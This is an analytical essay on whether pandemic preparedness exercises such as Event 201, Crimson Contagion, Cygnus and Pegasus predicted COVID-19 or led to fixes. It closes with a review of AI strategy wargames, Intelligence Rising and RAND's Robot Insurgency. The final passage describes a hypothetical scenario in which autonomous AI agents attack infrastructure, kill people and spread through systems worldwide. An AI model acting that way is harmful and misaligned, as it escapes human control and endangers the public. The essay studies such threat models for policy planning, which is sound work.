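Every match between COVID-19 and the Clade X and Event 201 exercises came from the scenarios the designers wrote, not from the players. The designers deserve credit for some of these matches. In both scenarios, people with mild symptoms spread the virus, as they did in 2020, which is one reason airport screening did so little that year. But epidemiologists wrote that into the scenarios, and they could have put it in a memo without running a game. The players may well have had good ideas too, and a fair count of the outputs would have to start with the videos the centre posted of both exercises.

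The outputs that matched what happened in COVID-19 all come from Crimson Contagion, and they are specific. Federal plans made HHS the lead agency, but officials in the exercise disagreed about what that meant. Some thought HHS led the whole response, while others thought it led only on health and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) managed the wider consequences. The officials followed the second interpretation, and supporting agencies and states then did not know where to send their information. HHS and FEMA both sent briefings to the White House, which caused more confusion. In the real response, the White House moved the lead from HHS to FEMA in March 2020.

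States had similar trouble. With no standard form, they wrote essay-style requests for ventilators and drugs, often heard nothing, and sent them again. One state asked for its full allocation of ventilators and learned that HHS would decide whether it needed them. Government offices that sent staff home found they had too few laptops and that their remote-access systems could not carry the load. Chicago's health department put the cost of closing the city's schools at about $40 million a week, and state officials realised that some children got their only hot meal at school. Robert Kadlec, the HHS official in charge, signed the report's covering message on 9 December 2019, about three weeks before China reported the outbreak in Wuhan.

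These findings describe problems the American government already had in August 2019, including confusing laws, missing forms and a shortage of laptops. The four-day exercise brought them to light, though HHS wrote that it "confirmed" gaps in authority, funding and supplies, which suggests that some officials knew about them beforehand. Crimson Contagion was therefore a good diagnosis of weaknesses that a real pandemic would expose. This is arguably more useful than a forecast, and it did not depend on choosing the right virus.

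### Why the exercises missed the testing failure

Kelly Wroblewski of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, who had taken part in the Crimson Contagion exercise, told Scientific American that testing was "often overlooked in these simulations". The CDC began sending COVID-19 test kits to public health laboratories on 6 February 2020, and within three days laboratories were reporting that the kits did not work. The first laboratories that had developed their own tests waited until 29 February for permission to use them.

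The designers in effect started the exercises too late in the outbreak. At Clade X's first meeting, set four weeks after the first illness, the players learned from a briefing slide that the CDC had already developed a test. Crimson Contagion opened 47 days after the first American case. The CDC confirmed the first American case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020, so the equivalent date was 7 March, when the virus had already been spreading undetected for weeks. Players can't discover a failure in a step that the organisers assume has gone well. The designers could easily have added a scripted event in which the test kits fail, which would have given the players one of the main problems of February 2020.

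Scientific American found that none of the exercises had explored a White House that sidelined its own public health agency. Clade X was unlikely to produce this in play, because the president existed only in the script and the players were experienced people who had come to take a pandemic seriously. A former CDC director played the CDC director. HHS noticed the gap before COVID-19 reached the United States, and its after-action report recommends that future influenza exercises examine "the political aspects involved in managing pandemics".

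The third miss on the magazine's list, that biosecurity researchers did not expect the United States to be among the hardest-hit countries, is less clearly a failure of the exercises. The main evidence for it is the Global Health Security Index, which ranked the United States first among 195 countries for preparedness but is an assessment rather than an exercise. In Clade X, the United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and a tenth of all deaths, so its death rate is more than twice the world average. I would not give the exercise much credit for this, since the organisers scripted the figure, but it is hard to accuse them of complacency.

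### Sixty-five million deaths

The number people remember from Event 201 came from a model that Caitlin Rivers, an epidemiologist at the centre, finished a week before the exercise. The model starts outbreaks in 300 of the world's largest cities, each with one to four imported cases (Rivers, 2019, *Event 201 Model*). Each infected person passes the virus to 1.7 others on average, with city averages ranging from 1.1 to 2.6. Half of those infected become severely ill, and about 14 per cent of that half die, so 7 per cent of all those infected die. *CAPS* (Adalja and Warmbrod, 2019), the fact sheet on the fictional disease, gives the same death rates.

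Event 201's 65 million deaths, at a fatality rate of 7 per cent, imply about 930 million infections, or roughly one in eight people alive in 2019. The real virus spread more easily and killed a far smaller share of the people it infected. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 had led to 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 million to 16.6 million. Excess deaths are those above the number expected in normal years, so they include people who were never tested and people who died because hospitals were full. Event 201's toll is more than four times as high, over 18 months instead of 24.

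The 65 million figure estimates how many people would die if a virus this lethal spread and little stopped it, so it would be a mistake to score it as a forecast that was wrong by a factor of four. Rivers wrote that the model represents what could happen "in the absence of adequate control measures", and that real outbreaks tend to slow because people change their behaviour. In 2020 people stayed at home, many of them under government orders. The designers chose the lethality, and they wanted a very severe pandemic because a mild one would have given the players little to argue about.

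In Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), published on 24 January as the real outbreak began, the organisers wrote of their scenario that "we explicitly stated that it was not a prediction". They added that they were not now predicting 65 million deaths from the new virus, whose characteristics differed from those in their model. Snopes' *Did Health Experts ‘Predict’ New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* corrected viral stories about the figure. Even Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model*, which thought the figure far too high, introduced it as an estimate from a panel of experts. The death toll in Clade X had also been presented as a forecast. Business Insider reported that a disease like the fictional one could kill 900 million people if attempts at a vaccine kept failing, and a headline in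 The Week dropped the condition, reading "Global pandemic could wipe out 900 million people".

Crimson Contagion's figure of 586,000 American deaths was not a forecast either, although it looks like an accurate one. Reported American deaths from COVID-19 passed that number in May 2021, a little over a year into the pandemic. But HHS had picked a severe influenza because one of its objectives was to examine care for "an overwhelming number of patients". The scenario included a 90 per cent chance that the pandemic would be of very high severity, but that probability applied only within the story, after the virus had already reached Chicago. HHS never estimated how likely such a pandemic was, so it should get no credit for the match if Event 201's designers get no blame for their scenario's 65 million deaths.

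### The exercise people remember

Event 201's other claim to foresight is that its scenario used a coronavirus, about ten weeks before China reported the COVID-19 outbreak. Scientific American counted it among dozens of simulations and evaluations over two decades. Most of the best-known earlier exercises used other diseases. Dark Winter in 2001 and Atlantic Storm in 2005 used smallpox released as a weapon, Clade X used an engineered parainfluenza virus, and Crimson Contagion used bird flu.

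With that many attempts, a match somewhere is likely. Suppose that organisers ran 30 exercises, and that each had a 1 in 20 chance of featuring a coronavirus. The chance that at least one of them did is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

So there would be nearly a four in five chance that at least one exercise would seem prescient, even if nobody had any idea which disease was coming. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real effect. After the event, journalists and the public go back to the exercise that matched and forget the ones about smallpox. They also forget the parts of Event 201 that did not match, such as the Brazilian pig farms and the fictional antiviral drug.

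The designers did, however, model their virus largely on SARS, a deadly coronavirus that had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003. MERS, also a deadly coronavirus, had emerged since. Choosing a coronavirus showed good judgement about which threats deserved attention, but the designers made that choice when they set the premise, before anyone played.

The closest thing to a real forecast was in the exercise's name, Event 201. Ryan Morhard of the World Economic Forum told Scientific American that the world was seeing up to 200 epidemic events a year and that one would eventually cause a pandemic. He was right, but his forecast gave no date or probability, so it could hardly have been wrong.

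### Planning for influenza

Journalists remember the coronavirus exercise, but governments had mostly practised for flu, and this affected what their exercises could teach. In Crimson Contagion, the United States had a stockpile of H7N9 vaccine that did not match the new strain but could serve as a first, "priming" dose, and one class of antiviral drugs still worked. Participants spent much of their effort on who would get these doses and how states should request them, and they used three different names for the same vaccine. In early 2020 there was no coronavirus vaccine to distribute and no stockpile of a drug known to work.

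The best-documented case is from Britain. In October 2016 Public Health England, then the national public health agency, ran Exercise Cygnus over three days. The agency's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) counts more than 950 participants from government departments, the health service, eight local emergency planning groups and six prisons. They worked from their usual offices where possible, and the exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee. The scenario was an influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths.

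British plans divided the response to flu into detection, assessment, treatment, escalation and recovery, but Cygnus covered only treatment and escalation. It opened in week seven, with a vaccine ordered but not yet available, so its players never had to decide how to find the first cases or whether to try to contain them. As in the American exercises, play began after the stage where the real response went badly wrong. Britain abandoned community testing in spring 2020 just as COVID-19 was taking off, according to BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*.

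Within those limits, Cygnus produced some accurate outputs. In the exercise, hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, and local responders doubted that the care system could cope. In spring 2020, English hospitals discharged thousands of patients into care homes, many without a test. Public Health England concluded that British plans were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and noted that players' decisions rested on "unsubstantiated assumptions" about how the public would react.

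The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), found that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", flu, and that its flu plan was inadequate for a worldwide outbreak like COVID-19, as City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* reported. The inquiry also found that planners had paid too little attention to systems for testing, tracing and isolating people, according to NHS Providers (2024), which represents English health service trusts. It concluded that earlier coronavirus outbreaks in Asia and the Middle East had made one in Britain foreseeable, as Independent Nurse's *Government failed the public with fatal strategic flaws in pandemic plans* reported, and its chair, Baroness Hallett, blamed "groupthink" among ministers and officials.

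It is harder to say how much of this the exercises caused. Influenza was already at the top of the government's National Risk Register when Cygnus took place, so the assumption predated the exercise, which then helped to pass it on. Cygnus had left out family doctors, and in September 2018 the health service ran Exercise Pica to fill that gap, again with influenza, according to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). *PPP* (2023), a paper that officials drafted around the same time and the inquiry later released, proposed a programme of national flu exercises, including one in 2022. Each exercise found gaps in the flu plan, and another flu exercise was the obvious way to check whether anyone had closed them.

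Running exercises on a coronavirus instead of influenza might not have been enough to end Britain's reliance on its flu plan. The BBC reports that British officials also held exercises on coronavirus outbreaks in the 2010s, yet the flu plan remained the blueprint. Officials still used it in 2020 because it was the plan they had. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that critics fault the government for basing its early response to COVID-19 on the plan, and that Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, has said she regrets the reliance on it.

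## Did pandemic exercises improve preparedness?

Exercise Cygnus showed in 2016 that Britain's 2011 flu plan was inadequate, but the government did not replace the plan until March 2026, according to the UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*. Pandemic exercises have generally been much better at finding weaknesses than at getting them fixed. The strongest evidence that they lead to fixes comes from two older American exercises.

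### Smallpox, 2001 to 2006

Dark Winter, in June 2001, and Atlantic Storm, in 2005, both simulated a smallpox attack. American biosecurity think tanks ran them, and the participants included Madeleine Albright, a former US secretary of state, and Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former head of the World Health Organization (WHO). According to Scientific American, power struggles between federal and state leaders slowed the simulated response, hospitals could not handle the patients, and the vaccine ran out. Anyone who knew how many doses were in storage could have predicted the vaccine shortage without a game.

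Soon after Dark Winter, the US government committed to building a national supply of smallpox vaccine. In 2006 Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which included money for research on emerging infections. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins centre that helped to lead both exercises, says the exercises and the fresh memory of the 2001 terrorist and anthrax attacks encouraged Congress to act.

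The government would probably have bought most of the smallpox vaccine without Dark Winter. The CDC had ordered 40 million doses in September 2000, nine months before the game. The government placed a much larger order in November 2001, weeks after anthrax letters sent to newsrooms and senators had killed five people. Dark Winter may have helped to make officials think of smallpox when the letters arrived, but the letters look like the bigger cause.

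It is harder to tell whether the exercises influenced the 2006 law, because by then Congress had also seen SARS, the spread of bird flu in Asia and the federal government's poor response to Hurricane Katrina. Inglesby's claim is modest, since he also credits the attacks, but he helped run the exercises. The claim would be much stronger if a legislator had traced a clause in the law to something that happened during an exercise.

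Of the problems in the two exercises, the government dealt most thoroughly with the vaccine shortage, which it could solve by signing a contract. Disputes between federal and state authorities recurred in Crimson Contagion and in 2020.

### Unfinished business in 2020

Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, thinks biosecurity specialists too often drew the wrong lesson from their exercises. He compares an outbreak to a chess game in which the opening is containment while cases are few and the end game is a vaccine. In the "middle game", a country needs enough health workers and supplies to test and treat people, trace their contacts and quarantine them. Clade X's recommendations covered both faster vaccine production and a stronger public health system, but the discussion afterwards focused on vaccines. Scientific American reports that the same happened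 after Crimson Contagion.

The criticism fits what happened in 2020, when many American cities gave up contact tracing and the federal government offered no national plan for it. It is a little unfair to Inglesby, whose public list of urgent actions on 26 January 2020 included "very high numbers of reliable diagnostic tests" as well as vaccines. The interest in vaccines was also justified, since they arrived within a year and saved many lives. The imbalance probably arose because vaccine research is easier to buy. One agency can sign the contract, whereas contact tracing depends on thousands of local health departments hiring people and paying them through years without an epidemic.

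The United States had about 20 months between Clade X and its first case of COVID-19. The Trump administration dismantled the White House office for pandemic preparedness the same year as the exercise. By contrast, HHS finished its report on Crimson Contagion only weeks before the outbreak in Wuhan, which left too little time to rewrite federal law.

An earlier exercise, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2017, had pointed to poor co-ordination between companies and governments over medical supplies. Ryan Morhard and his colleagues began building a network to fix this, but it was unfinished when COVID-19 arrived. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines for emerging diseases, was launched at about the time of the exercise, but its founders must have planned it well before then, so it should not be counted as a result.

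Britain did act on part of what it learned from Cygnus. In the programme of work that followed, officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, which gave the government a starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. The UK government (2026) acknowledges in its pandemic strategy for England that the draft lacked some of the powers COVID-19 required.

The harder problem in Cygnus was what would happen when hospitals moved patients into a care system that might not cope. The 2026 strategy still lists a plan for safe hospital discharges in a pandemic as work to be done, with a target of March 2027, more than ten years after local responders raised the problem. A small team can write a bill, but a discharge plan needs hospitals, councils and thousands of private care homes to agree on who takes which patients and who pays.

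Secrecy made it easier to leave such things undone. The government did not publish its report on Cygnus until 2020, four years after the exercise. In its *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asks the UK's four governments to publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevents it. Within six months, they should also publish an action plan listing the specific steps they will take and the body responsible for each. On that timetable, the public would have had the Cygnus report by January 2017 and the action plan by April.

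### Taiwan's drills

Taiwan is the usual example of exercises that worked. More than 70 people there died of SARS in 2003, and the government then mapped out its emergency-response network. J. Stephen Morrison of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told Scientific American that Taiwan had held outbreak exercises every year for the next 17 years. By August 2020 it had recorded seven deaths from COVID-19. (Thousands more people died in the Omicron wave of 2022, by which time vaccines were available.)

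The drills may well have helped, but Taiwan had many other advantages. *Pandemic influenza preparedness and health systems challenges in Asia* (Hanvoravongchai, Adisasmito and colleagues, 2010) compared six health systems as they stood in 2008. Taiwan had universal health insurance and spent about $970 a person on health, compared with $113 in Thailand and $46 in Viet Nam. It held enough antiviral drugs to treat 10 per cent of its people, while Thailand and Indonesia had enough for about 1 per cent. It had a plan for finding extra health workers in a pandemic, which most of the others lacked. After SARS, Taiwan also amended its communicable disease law, which is the basis for the command centre that ran the response in 2020.

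SARS probably led to several of these advantages as well as the drills. The epidemic gave politicians a reason to pay for stockpiles, change the law and hold exercises, and gave the public a reason to accept quarantine. Because all of this happened together in one place, nobody can say how many lives the drills saved. A government that practises every year is also likely to take epidemics seriously in other ways.

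Comparisons with other countries are inconclusive. Viet Nam, which had 63 SARS cases and whose health spending was about a twentieth of Taiwan's, also responded quickly in 2020. That suggests experience mattered more than money. But New Zealand, which had no SARS epidemic, also contained the virus. Scott Dowell of the Gates Foundation, who has taken part in several simulations, attributes the successes to early, decisive action by leaders. Morrison doubts that simulations alone can persuade politicians to spend money, and wonders whether they have to live through an epidemic first. A better test would compare places that share a history and laws but held drills more or less often, such as districts within Taiwan.

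Clearer evidence comes from a single Taiwanese exercise, which was not one of the yearly drills. New Taipei City, with more than 4 million people, wrote a lockdown plan in two weeks and tested it in a 70-minute tabletop exercise on 20 April 2020. *A COVID-19 Lockdown Tabletop Exercise in New Taipei City, Taiwan* (Lo, Lin and Cheng, 2021) describes how 20 units, including the police, the military and the transport department, worked through 15 situations. The police and the district offices turned out to have different arrangements for traffic checkpoints and shifts. The city then asked for a single department to take charge of each procedure. For example, the mayor put the travel department in charge of crowds at tourist sites and required the police and others to work with it.

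The experts watching also objected to lifting all restrictions at once, so the city rewrote that part of the plan. From 4 May it reopened in two stages, each split into two batches. This account describes the exercise as a success, but some caution is warranted because two of the three people who wrote it appear to be closely involved in the city's emergency work. The players had also rehearsed, so they had little left to discover on the day. Still, the changes are specific, and the city put the new reopening rules into practice within two weeks.

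An exercise can correctly identify a gap without leading to any change, because closing the gap requires a person responsible for it, money and a deadline. In New Taipei, the mayor assigned responsibility, the changes cost little, and the virus created a deadline. The organisers of most exercises cannot provide any of these. HHS, for example, could report that its own authority was unclear, but only Congress or the White House could clarify it.

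### Exercises since COVID-19

Johns Hopkins, the WHO and the Gates Foundation ran Catastrophic Contagion in Brussels on 23 October 2022. Ten current and former health ministers and senior officials, along with Bill Gates, played an emergency advisory board facing a virus that was deadlier than COVID-19 and hit children hardest. The players were experienced, but none had the power to carry out the exercise's recommendations. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Catastrophic Contagion*, they disagreed about whether to close schools or restrict travel. The disagreement is a useful output because it shows that people who had just been through a pandemic had still not settled these questions.

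The organisers' recommendations were much vaguer. They wanted leaders to prepare for early decisions, and countries to set up a global network of public health leaders, build trust, reduce misinformation and share scarce supplies more fairly. They addressed these recommendations to "leaders", "countries" and "WHO member states", with no budget or dates. WHO members have since adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but they began negotiating it before the exercise, so the exercise deserves little credit for it.

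The WHO's exercises for individual countries are closer to the people who write the plans. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* (Chugh, Akande and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first four, held in Costa Rica, Lebanon, the Cook Islands and Mongolia in 2022 and 2023 with 145 participants in all. Each exercise was based on a new influenza virus. In all four countries, players were unsure how agencies should work together. In Mongolia, they could not tell which agency would lead if an outbreak spread from animals to people. Costa Rica's draft plan covered little beyond the health sector, and many players there had never come across the country's strategy for communicating health risks.

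Players proposed some concrete next steps, such as reviving a dormant commission on risk communication in Costa Rica and having the deputy prime minister chair a planning group in Mongolia. The published evidence of benefit, though, is a survey in which more than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared. Chugh and colleagues, many of whom work for the WHO, recommend using the action plan to settle how agencies will share responsibility. They do not report whether any of the four countries finished its new plan, and when they wrote, Mongolia was still deciding what its plan should cover.

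In September 2026, CEPI and Indonesia's health ministry brought more than 120 experts to Jakarta for another tabletop exercise. CEPI's *Indonesia steps up Southeast Asia's outbreak preparedness with pandemic simulation exercise* (2026), published on the opening day, already described the exercise as one that would strengthen vaccine development.

### Exercise Pegasus

Britain's Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, is the best test so far of whether a government can do better at acting on an exercise's findings. It was the largest pandemic simulation in British history, according to the UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), and involved every government department. About 6,000 professionals took part in each phase.

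The designers avoided two of the faults of Cygnus. They chose a new enterovirus from a fictional island instead of influenza, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. They also began when the disease emerged and then moved on to containment and mitigation, so players faced the early stage that Cygnus had skipped. However, the three main exercise days were three weeks apart, and a member of the House of Lords pointed out that a real pandemic exhausts people without giving them breaks.

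In March 2026 the government published its new strategy, which draws on early findings from Pegasus. It gives a lead department and a rough date for each finding.

| Early finding from Pegasus | Promised response | Lead | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making roles are unclear, especially for local bodies | Define what local responders must do | Health department, Cabinet Office and local government ministry | 2027–2028 |
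| Departments need to agree which workers get protective equipment first | A shared model for buying and rationing it | Cabinet Office and health department | 2027–2028 |
| Infection-control guidance is unclear for social care | New guidance and training | Health department | 2027–2028 |
| Too little capacity to check that masks fit their wearers | "Explore" ways to improve it | Health department and NHS England | 2027–2028 |
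| Earlier work on emergency powers proved valuable | A draft law for every type of pandemic | Health department | March 2027 |

This is an improvement on Cygnus, although some of the promises are loosely worded. For example, the health department could meet its commitment to explore ways to improve mask fitting without fitting any more masks. There is also about £1 billion of funding over the current spending period, but it is for health protection in general. In January 2026 a member of the Lords said that local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area, were clearer about their roles after Pegasus but could not afford to keep the staff they had trained for it. According to Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*, the minister replied that health had received extra funding and that she hoped any further questions about money would come after a new protocol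 was tested in March.

The government has been much slower to publish its findings. Live play ended on 5 November 2025, so the inquiry's three-month limit made the report due in early February 2026. When asked about the limit, a health minister said the report would come "in due course" (Parallel Parliament, *Infectious Diseases*, 2025). The government regards a fourth phase, on recovery, as part of the same exercise and planned to hold it in June 2026, but even three months from then ended in September. Ministers have promised the report for winter 2026 but had not published it by early December.

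In the Scottish Government's *Results from pandemic exercise Pegasus* (2026), officials refused a request for the interim findings, saying that releasing them would harm the exercise and its analysis, which were both still under way. This is reasonable for a few months, since players who have read the findings may behave differently in the next phase. But until the findings are released, outsiders cannot check whether the strategy deals with the most serious problems found in Pegasus or only the most convenient ones.

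The strategy's timetable also follows a familiar order, with testing supplies first and contact tracing later. The government plans to stockpile testing chemicals and equipment by March 2027, but it does not expect to finish a contact-tracing service big enough for any pandemic until between 2028 and 2030. Contact tracing is a large part of Konyndyk's middle game, and Britain would still be building the service if a pandemic began in 2027.

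## What have AI strategy wargames produced?

Designers of pandemic exercises could model their viruses on SARS or influenza, but designers of AI strategy wargames have no precedent to use because nobody has yet seen how a race to build AI more capable than people ends. Their games rely on rules they invented, a facilitator's judgement and the players' existing beliefs. Any of these may be the source of a story that recurs across games.

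### How Intelligence Rising works

In 2017 Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and two researchers in Oxford began trying out free-form role-plays about AI. Players could attempt almost anything, and the facilitator decided what happened. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, China preparing to build a small city on Mars, and insiders anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent confident that a new human-level AI was safe. Avin and colleagues found it hard to spot patterns in games this loose, so in 2019 they and a wider group of designers built a structured version. CSER says the game, *Intelligence Rising*, is meant to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions about AI.

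The structured game has four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, typically an American one such as Alphabet or Microsoft and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. The designers tried adding other actors in early games, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams with no advanced AI research and no power to regulate it had few moves and rarely changed the result.

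Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, then each commits to its moves without knowing the others' choices. The facilitator works out all the results together. A team may take up to two policy actions of any kind, from a visa scheme to a naval blockade. It also divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart of AI advances on which each level unlocks the next. One branch covers AI that handles language and models the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. Teams can keep their policy actions or research secret.

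The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power (roughly its influence, military force and hacking ability), and uses these scores and dice to settle contested moves. A global stability score starts at 7 out of 10. A single turn might combine several example moves from Gruetzemacher and colleagues: Alphabet opens research hubs in Europe and Africa, the American government gives more visas to AI researchers, Tencent recruits through its video games, and the Chinese government secretly tries to break into Alphabet's systems. The facilitator would announce the first three results to everyone and tell the Chinese players privately what their hackers had found.

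The fourth and last level of the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys a level-four system, the facilitator makes a safety check with dice. Several teams often reach this level on the final turn. Each then rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for the story to end badly. Suppose every system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. A single deployment goes well four times in five, but the chance that three deployments all go well is only

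0.8³ ≈ 0.51

Under this rule, a crowded finish is more dangerous than a lone winner even if every team is equally careful.

The designers also made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, partly to persuade players that AI might advance faster than they expect. Avin and colleagues tell players about this choice at every debrief.

### What recurred in 43 games

Between September 2020 and July 2024, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran 43 games totaling almost 200 hours of play. Alexander Saeri, who had run none of the games, then led the three through a structured review. Each facilitator separately listed recurring storylines, strategies and behaviour, and together they grouped the entries into 12 clusters.

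The games they describe tend to follow a similar course. Teams begin by stealing one another's research. Companies recruit talent and race up the technology tree, while governments deal with problems caused by the last generation of AI. By the fourth turn, global stability has typically fallen to 2 or 3. Near the end, governments often try to nationalise their companies or partner with them, and in quite a few games the side that is behind attacks the leader. In about a third of the more recent games, the Chinese team seized Taiwan's main chip manufacturer by force, which slowed AI progress in the West without stopping it. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games.

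The games that ended well usually involved co-operation between the two governments. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a good ending was most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and signed agreements that each side could verify. In almost every game, at least one team pushed for AI safety, sometimes starting only halfway through, but that did not guarantee a good ending.

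At the end of almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy a level-four system the choice of waiting. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players came from backgrounds where such concerns are familiar. Some players agreed to pause development before anyone had reached level four, and the facilitators say these pauses often prevented a catastrophe.

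Luck is an unlikely explanation. The facilitators give no exact count of the teams that faced the choice, but suppose there were 40, and that each had a one in ten chance of waiting. The chance that all 40 would still deploy is

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015

Something in the game, the players or the situation it imitates must have pushed them all the same way.

The rest of the evidence is weaker. The clusters are based on what three facilitators remembered, with help from notes. Facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and wrote a client report for about a quarter. The form asked them to rank 11 themes, such as espionage and military threats, but the paper mostly describes how common the storylines were with words like "often" and "usually" instead of counts, so a reader cannot tell whether "often" means 15 games or 35. The three facilitators had also helped to design the game, and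 they wrote the paper with Saeri. They regularly shared lessons between games, so their memories are not independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of these limits.

Recruitment narrowed the range of players. Five of the games took place at conferences for effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI risk. These games drew 20 to 60 people each, compared with the usual 8 to 12 elsewhere, so they probably account for about a third of all players. The other groups came by word of mouth and included think tanks, university courses, insurers and AI companies. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Their knowledge made the play better informed, but the same assumptions about AI probably recurred across games.

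### Where the storylines came from

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the rules relevant to most of their storylines, so readers can separate what the designers and facilitators supplied from what the players added.

| Recurring storyline | Supplied by the rules or the facilitator | Added by the players |
|---|---|---|
| Governments react too late | Two policy actions per two-year turn, while new AI products keep creating problems | Government teams work on misinformation and data rules while companies approach level four |
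| Teams hack one another | A cyber-power score and secret moves | The choice of targets, and alliances to pool defences |
| China nationalises its AI companies more easily than the US does | Extra dice checks for the US team, to represent Congress or the courts | Chinese government and company players plan together at one table without instructions to do so |
| Treaties to slow AI break down | In some games, a secret question to each party about whether it will cheat | Usually at least one team with strong AI research cheats |
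| American policy swings | An election every two turns, decided partly by dice | How the new president behaves |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | Victory conditions and power scores | The decision to attack |

The first storyline depends most on the rules. The designers write that they built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments act early. They then saw companies race ahead of governments in most games. They also limited each government to two policy actions in two years, although a real administration can pass a law, fund a research institute and negotiate a treaty in the same month. Players contributed to the result by using their few actions on the last problem instead of the next one, but the rules made those choices more harmful by making actions scarce.

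The trouble that American players had in nationalising companies also came largely from a facilitator ruling. The facilitators believed that Congress and the courts would resist, so they made the American team pass extra checks. They may well be right about American politics, but the game's outcome is not evidence for a belief they built into it.

The runner-up's attack came more from the players, since no rule required it. If everyone believes that the first country to deploy level-four AI will dominate the rest, the country in second place has a motive to strike before that happens. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that running the game made them much more worried about such an attack, and that they now consider it essential for rivals to agree in advance that each will keep its autonomy. Their argument deserves governments' attention, but its merit doesn't depend on the game. The game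 adds the observation that players who had not come with this argument in mind kept acting on it, at least in a world whose rules made second place look like defeat.

Players' beliefs shaped the portrayal of China even more than the rules did. The facilitators found that players usually portrayed the Chinese government as steady and at least as careful about safety as the American one. The facilitators also say that over the years they have grown "more accepting" of China winning an AI race, provided that Western states keep their autonomy. Part of their case is a value judgement independent of the games, that losing a race is better than a global catastrophe. The rest depends on how players imagined the Chinese government. Those players came mainly from Europe and the United States, and only one in-person game took place in Asia, in Singapore. The facilitators noticed that most players were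 less comfortable playing Chinese roles, and that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. The players' version of the Chinese leadership is therefore weak evidence about the real one.

The facilitators also decided which of the players' views counted as mistakes. Players often refused to believe that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this as a misconception. They allow that the players may have been judging markets realistically, but also suggest a failure of imagination, citing the East India Company's dominance in the 1700s. Other facilitators might have reported the same resistance as a finding.

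The refusal to delay deployment is the storyline hardest to attribute to the players' shared concern about AI risk, since that concern would have led more of them to wait. They did not overlook the option, because the facilitators put the choice to them directly. On this reading, the result is evidence that even people who understand the danger will deploy when a rival is close behind.

There are two reasons for doubt. First, the decision often came on the final turn, when a team could gain nothing by waiting, whereas a real company would still exist the following year. Second, the players were portraying someone else. A player who is worried about AI risk may well believe that technology companies are reckless and so play a reckless one. In that case, the players' shared beliefs did shape the result, through their opinion of the companies rather than their own preferences.

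Facilitators could separate these explanations with little extra work. At the debrief, they could ask each team that deployed whether it would have made the same choice on its own behalf, and whether it thought the real company would. They could also run half the games with two extra turns after the first deployment, so that waiting might benefit a team. Bartels would call this an alternative conditions game. Without such a comparison, the result shows that a deadline and a rival were enough to make safety-minded people deploy in a game, but it is much weaker evidence of how a real board would act.

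Some of the paper's advice did not come from play. One of its five main messages to policymakers is that a few companies and governments hold most of the power over AI. The paper supports this by citing the market for AI chips and the concentration of talented researchers in a few companies. The game could hardly have tested the claim, since the designers began it with only four teams, representing the actors they thought mattered most.

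### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND, a policy institute, has asked the narrower question of what the American government would want to have ready when an AI crisis begins. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025 as part of a series called Day After exercises.

Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation, so that RAND could repeat the game with different groups. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser and led the meeting. The crisis took place 12 to 18 months in the future, and players could assume that little else in the world had changed.

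In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, players learn that a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, intelligence agencies have traced the attack to AI agents acting on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their goals are unknown. The second turn happens regardless of what the players recommended in the first, and no one plays the agents, so Robot Insurgency is a tabletop exercise, not a wargame. Facilitators don't have to rule on whether a plan would have worked, which removes one way they could influence the results.

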